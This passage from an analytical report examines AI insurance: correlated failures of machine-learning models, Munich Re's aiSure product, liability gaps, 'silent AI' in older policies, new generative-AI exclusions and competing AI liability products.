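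Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, tried to measure the extent to which models fail together. Li and Sarna work at Munich Re, and Lin at its subsidiary Hartford Steam Boiler. They used the Pearson correlation for errors in predicted numbers, counting anything above 0.7 as strong, and a related measure called phi-K for answers that are either right or wrong.

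The researchers first trained different kinds of model on the same data. When the models predicted Californian house prices, the errors of every pair were positively correlated, and the correlations were strong between similar kinds of model. When the data were pictures of common objects, the correlations were strong between similar models but often weak between different ones. Correlations were more widespread among language models from different developers that the researchers had trained further on the same financial news.

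In another test, they built eight house-price models with the same algorithm and left a different piece of information out of each. The models' errors were moderately to strongly correlated. The correlations were strongest among models that left out something unimportant, such as the number of households, and kept the best predictors, location and income.

The last test is the most relevant to foundation models. The researchers adapted the same models to several tasks and compared average error rates. A model that did badly on one set of images tended to do badly on the others. The pattern also held for three collections of text about sentiment or emotion, but was weaker for sorting news by topic.

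These results support Berger's concern, but they don't show how many insured losses would coincide. In the first two tests, the models all answered the same questions, which makes some correlation unavoidable. If a house sells for far less than it is worth, every model will overvalue it. But two banks with similar fraud models see different payments, and would suffer losses together only if the same kind of fraud reached both. The last test compared different foundation models, not one model before and after an update. The samples were also small, with 500 test images from each collection, and the researchers did not tune the models for accuracy.

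Von Gablenz told Munich Re that the team uses its research to control accumulation. For example, Bärnreuther said that the team caps the total amount it insures across all fraud models and tries to have a mix of foundation models behind its copyright policies. A mix should help if one provider releases a bad update. It will help less with weaknesses that all language models share. Li and colleagues found correlations between models from different developers, which suggest that such weaknesses exist.

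### How serious is the risk now?

Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for about 80% of the market for foundation models. A flaw in any of their models could quickly reach thousands of insured companies. Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* that Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, has also warned that such a failure could cross industries and national borders. An insurer can limit its hurricane losses by also selling policies far from the coast, but spreading policies across regions would not help much with AI model failures.

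Trout and colleagues call correlated losses of this kind a serious risk. They write that insurers currently limit it in two blunt but effective ways, by excluding large outages at foundation model providers and by keeping policy limits low, in the tens of millions of dollars. The danger is also smaller because each provider has several families of models that fail in different ways, most application developers keep a backup from another provider, and developers fix faults quickly. Backups help most in an outage, when the fault is obvious, and less when a model has been giving slightly worse answers for months or has already produced images that infringe someone's copyright.

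Exclusions and low limits protect the insurer but leave customers with the loss. The size of the risk is also hard to estimate. According to Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, the insurer Allianz Commercial found that confirmed AI losses are relatively low, but that most insurers are not yet set up to track them.

aiSure's structure gives Munich Re some protection. According to the public descriptions that Leung and colleagues compared, each guarantee has its own limit and vendors report regularly on how their models perform. If 200 guarantees each have a limit of €250,000, Munich Re can lose at most €50 million on them, even if one foundation model makes them all fail. Regular reports can reveal a group of models that is getting worse before the losses become very large, although they are little help if the models fail overnight.

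None of this reduces the total loss. Customers would bear any losses above their limits, and other insurers would receive claims from the same failure. Munich Re could receive some of those claims too, as a reinsurer of those insurers.

Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers this kind of accumulation across many policyholders. They considered several ways to spread the loss, including shared insurance pools, government support and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. A hurricane bond can use wind speed as its trigger. There is no agreed equivalent for AI, because the length of an outage or the withdrawal of a faulty update may have little relation to the insured companies' losses.

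## Who pays when AI causes a loss, and what has the team argued?

When an AI model injures someone or costs a customer money, what a liability insurer pays depends on whom the law holds responsible, and several companies may have contributed to the model. Munich Re's *Mind the Gap* (2024), the team's white paper about the United States, argued that courts will struggle to decide who is liable for AI's mistakes. Because coverage depends on who is liable, insurers also cannot be sure which AI losses their older policies cover, and they have not charged for them.

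### Why liability is hard to assign

Suppose a clinic buys a chatbot that a vendor built on another company's foundation model, and the chatbot tells a seriously ill patient to stay at home. To win a negligence case, the patient would usually have to show that the clinic, the vendor or the model's developer owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the harm. The existing rules work well enough if an employee plainly made a mistake in setting up the chatbot.

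Without such a mistake, each step becomes harder. Courts make allowances for human error, but they might expect more care from a machine. The developer may be unable to explain the chatbot's answer, and all three companies may have contributed to it. A court might even decide that the developer should not be liable because the model behaved so unexpectedly, much as an employer may not be liable when an employee acts outside the job. The outcome would then depend largely on which side had the burden of proof.

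The point about unexpected behaviour is weaker than the others because the team's own work undermines it. A vendor that has measured a 3% error rate and insured against it can hardly say it didn't foresee errors. American courts also tend to ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not exactly how it happened.

Regulators had already refused to accept AI as an excuse. A tutoring company paid $365,000 to settle a claim that its hiring software discriminated against older applicants. The US employment regulator has also warned that an employer can be liable for a discriminatory tool even if the vendor said it was fair.

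Berger took a similar view in April 2025, in an interview for Emerj's *Global AI Regulations and Their Impact on Industry Leaders*. He said that responsibility for hallucinations should fall on the companies that adopt AI, and potentially on the developers, rather than on the people affected. He cited the Canadian airline that had to honour its chatbot's false promise although it had not built the model. The chatbot had linked to the correct policy, but the airline could not explain why the passenger should have doubted the chatbot. The dispute was between the airline and its customer, so it did not settle the harder question of whether an airline can recover such a loss from its supplier.

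Berger also contrasted the European Union, which sets rules in advance, with the United States, where court cases often set them afterwards. This describes the EU's AI Act fairly well, but the act mainly imposes duties and fines and does not specify who compensates a victim. On compensation, the white paper cited a proposed EU directive on defective products, which the EU adopted in October 2024. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers, including AI developers, liable to individuals for injury, property damage and loss of personal data caused by defects, without proof of negligence. It does not cover purely financial losses. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over AI under ordinary fault rules.

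### What 137 lawsuits can show

The white paper's main evidence is a count of lawsuits. By February 2024, a volunteer-run database at George Washington University listed 137 cases, mostly American, the oldest from 2004. The team sorted them by the harm alleged. Discrimination cases rose in 2018 and 2019 as landlords and lenders used more models. Privacy cases against Clearview AI, which had collected photographs of faces from the web, came next, followed by injury cases over Tesla's Autopilot. Copyright and defamation cases increased after the release of ChatGPT.

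The count shows that people sue over many kinds of AI in many industries, but not that AI became more dangerous, because the number of lawsuits would also rise if more people used equally safe models. One company's conduct can produce several cases, as Clearview's did, and disputes that end in a private settlement may never appear in the count. Some of the cases were not about AI mistakes, such as the litigation over DABUS, a system whose creator wanted patent offices to recognise it as an inventor.

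Most of the cases were also unfinished, so the team could not say how much defendants would have to pay. An insurer needs both that figure and the number of claims to set a price.

The team's forecast of more lawsuits was right. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) cites a study by the broker Gallagher in which AI-related lawsuits more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. According to Hinton, investors filed 22 AI-related class actions in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025. But many investors sue over what executives said about AI rather than over a model's errors, and aiSure is not designed for such claims.

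### Silent AI in older policies

Insurers use the term "silent AI" for AI losses that a policy might cover because its wording neither includes nor excludes them. The white paper gives the example of a chemical plant whose control software exceeds safety limits and starts a fire. The plant's property policy would probably pay for the building, its general liability policy for bystanders' injuries, and its workers' compensation policy for employees' injuries. An insurer that sold all three could pay three times for one software error that it never considered when it set the premiums.

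The team went through the main kinds of loss and judged how well the usual American policies covered them in 2024:

| Loss | Cover in older policies | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Injury and property damage | Mostly covered | The policies pay for physical harm and did not exclude AI |
| Lawsuits against company directors over AI | Probably covered | Directors' and officers' insurance covers such suits |
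| Copyright infringement | Uncertain | Several policies might pay for part of the loss |
| Regulators' fines | Uncertain | Most US states forbid insurance for punitive fines |
| A company's own financial loss | Mostly not covered | There is often no physical damage, cyberattack or liable vendor |
| Discrimination | Mostly not covered | Common policies exclude it, and many companies lack the special policy for employers |

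The first row is more accurate for companies that use AI than for those that sell it. Many general liability policies exclude injuries caused by software that the policyholder sells, and technology errors and omissions policies typically exclude injuries altogether. A vendor whose software started the fire could be left without cover from either policy. The white paper is also too optimistic in saying that general liability insurance will usually cover product recalls. The standard American policy excludes the cost of a recall, and the paper itself lists recalls among common exclusions.

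Its case is strongest on financial losses. A carmaker might have to stop production for weeks while it retrains a model that adjusts axles badly. There has been no fire or hack, and the vendor may not have broken any promise. Since occasional errors are normal, the model may not even have "failed" in the sense that a cyber policy requires. aiSure can cover such a loss, and it pays without proof of negligence.

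The team has a commercial interest in finding such gaps. It wrote that clients often ask whether their existing policies already cover AI, and in its answer it directs them to the losses that aiSure insures. Munich Re also benefits if insurers move AI out of older policies, because it reinsures many of those policies and would bear part of any unexpected claims. These interests don't make the analysis wrong, and the team acknowledged that earlier studies by brokers and an insurer had reached contradictory conclusions. But a buyer should check the wording of its own policies before accepting that it has a gap.

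### Is AI a separate risk?

Berger went further at the Canadian conference in 2025, saying that insurers should treat AI as a distinct exposure rather than a hidden part of traditional cover, Urosevic reports. So far, he said, some insurers were excluding AI from general liability policies, while others were selling dedicated products.

There is a reasonable case against treating AI separately. The law firm Fenwick points out in *The End of 'Silent AI'?* that cover usually depends on the legal nature of a claim, not on the technology behind it. If an accountant files a wrong tax return, the client loses the same amount whether a trainee or a model made the mistake. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, made a similar comparison with junior staff after surveying its members in 2025.

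But unlike a trainee, a model can repeat the same mistake in thousands of offices. That may justify charging more for the accountant's existing policy, but it doesn't require a new one. A new policy makes more sense for losses that occur when nobody was negligent. Berger made a similar distinction in 2024, when he told Risk & Insurance that if a cyberattack shuts down a model, the lost business is an ordinary cyber claim.

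In its white paper, the team predicted that AI insurance would develop as cyber insurance had. The first cyber policies were tailor-made and covered specific losses. As losses grew, insurers realised that one attack could affect many clients and that they might have to pay under their property and liability policies. They excluded cyber losses from those policies, which led more companies to buy separate cover, and the new policies gradually became standard. In early 2024 the team thought AI was at the first of these stages and expected exclusions to follow, although it knew of none yet.

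That forecast was correct, but insurers began to exclude AI before any disaster comparable to the NotPetya attack of 2017. Leung and colleagues recount that the problem of silent cyber cover emerged after that attack, and that Lloyd's then required clearer wording in its property reinsurance by 2020.

AI is also harder than cyber risk to separate from the rest of a company's business. A cyber insurer can usually ask whether somebody broke into a system or the system stopped working, but AI might have caused the loss, served as a tool, been the faulty product or just been in use at the time. If a company's employees use AI for most of their work, a broad AI exclusion could make its ordinary liability policy almost worthless, so buyers have more reason to resist one. The market may therefore end up with AI cover spread over several older policies instead of one standard AI policy.

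### Exclusions and rival policies

In January 2026, three optional exclusions for generative AI took effect in the standard liability wording that Verisk, a data company, writes for American insurers. One, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for "personal and advertising injury" that arises from generative AI. The second removes cover for bodily injury and property damage as well. The third removes cover only for bodily injury and property damage, in the part of the policy that deals with a company's products and completed work.

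In one case from the white paper, a plumber asks an image model for a mascot of two Italian plumbers, puts the picture on a company car and gets sued by Nintendo because the mascot looks like Super Mario. The plumber's general liability policy might have paid in 2024, since it covered accidental copyright infringement in advertising, but with the new exclusion it probably would not. The chemical plant would be less affected if its control software only makes predictions, because Verisk's exclusions are limited to generative AI.

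W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, wrote a much broader exclusion for its directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability policies. According to Policyholder Pulse, it excludes claims arising from any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI, or from statements about AI. Read literally, it could leave an accountant without cover for bad advice that a chatbot helped write.

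Nobody yet knows how common these exclusions will become. Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption but said some insurers might prefer to charge extra for the risk.

Other companies have started to sell the cover that the exclusions remove. Armilla launched an AI liability policy in April 2025 with insurers including Chaucer, and by January 2026 it offered limits of up to $25 million. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that emerged in July 2025, advertises cover of up to $50 million and ties it to an audit against its own safety standard. In March 2026 Munich Re's subsidiary Hartford Steam Boiler (HSB) launched an AI liability policy for small businesses. According to the earlier white paper,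 these businesses, like the plumber's, often lack the range of policies that protects a large company.

To compare such products, Leung and colleagues listed 55 ways in which AI can cause or contribute to a loss, from hallucinations to deepfake fraud. Three people checked each threat against 26 products, older policies and exclusions. Going by public claims, aiSure covered 12 of the threats, Armilla's liability policy covered 30 and AIUC's covered 44. One of Berkley's exclusions ruled out 39.

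These numbers are based on insurers' public statements, not their contracts. The researchers counted a threat as covered if a product page named it. A broad phrase such as "AI agent failure" could count for many threats at once, and some of the 55 threats overlap. AIUC's customers are therefore not necessarily better protected than Munich Re's. aiSure's narrower promise may be easier to enforce because the parties agree in advance on how to measure a failure, but confirming that would require seeing the contracts and a record of paid claims.

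### How many losses have there been?

Confirmed losses from AI are still few. Allianz's *AI Risk*, published in July 2026, reported that AI would not yet rank among the most significant causes of loss by claims alone. It added that the data may understate the risk, because AI's part in a cyberattack or a bad business decision is often impossible to prove. Allianz's November study, which Hinton covered, put AI outside the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers. According to LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026), the company was tracking claims worth millions of euros. Some were for accidents that claimants blamed on faulty AI safety systems in vehicles, and Allianz thought such cases could cost the industry around $100 million.

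The Lloyd's survey had found only modest concern a year earlier, with 18% of responses rating policyholders' management of AI risk as inadequate. But it drew only 144 responses, and many underwriters found the questions difficult because they had no claims data and often did not know whether a client used AI.

Allianz sells insurance too, so it has its own reasons to warn of hidden losses. Its finding that confirmed losses are few is more persuasive, since it doesn't help sales. But that finding does not refute *Mind the Gap*, because claims data cover only losses that somebody tried to claim for. Allianz is therefore least likely to see the losses that Munich Re considers uninsured. For example, a carmaker with no policy that would pay for a badly trained model will probably bear the loss without telling an insurer.

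### Can insurers make AI safer?

Supporters of AI insurance hope it will do more than pay for losses. In an interview summarised in Munich Re's *Generating content with AI*, von Gablenz described premiums as a "soft regulation" signal of a model's quality. Berger told Emerj that a premium lets a company compare the cost of risk between two models, and that companies had asked Munich Re which techniques would make their models insurable.

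aiSure requires a technical review and regular performance reports, which give vendors a reason to test on realistic data and to retrain a model before its performance drops. This pressure is limited because a vendor that fails the review can still sell its model without insurance. Munich Re has not published a comparison of insured and uninsured models that would show how much these requirements improve a model.

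They are even less likely to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a model has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing €10 billion of harm. The expected harm is €1 million a year, but if the policy's limit is €50 million, the insurer's expected cost is only €5,000. A safety measure that halved the risk for €100,000 a year would spare society €500,000 a year in expected harm but save the insurer only €2,500. The policy might also not pay at all, because aiSure's usual trigger is an error rate in a defined task. A model could meet its target for answering customers' questions and still be able to help someone design a weapon.

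Trout, who works for AIUC, and colleagues give the best reply. They argue that insurers have made new technologies safer before. In 1894 insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment, and its mark became a condition of insurance and later part of the law. Insurers also have a stronger motive than ordinary auditors to catch dangerous systems, because they lose money if they approve one. Trout and colleagues think AI cover worth billions of dollars is possible by 2030, which would justify insurers spending much more on prevention.

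They accept that private insurers cannot cover the largest disasters. They suggest catastrophe bonds, government support and a mutual insurer owned by the developers of the most advanced models. The mutual would be partly based on arrangements in the nuclear industry. Because each developer would help pay for the others' accidents, it would have a reason to insist that they take precautions.

This answers the objection about low limits, but it depends on institutions that do not yet exist. In the historical examples, electrical fires were common enough for insurers to learn from them, and the fall in workplace injuries that Trout and colleagues cite came after governments had clarified employers' liability and made insurance compulsory. Insurers might not see a similar series of smaller losses before an AI catastrophe. For now, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures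 at foundation model providers, which leaves insurers little financial reason to press for safety at the companies whose models could do the most damage.
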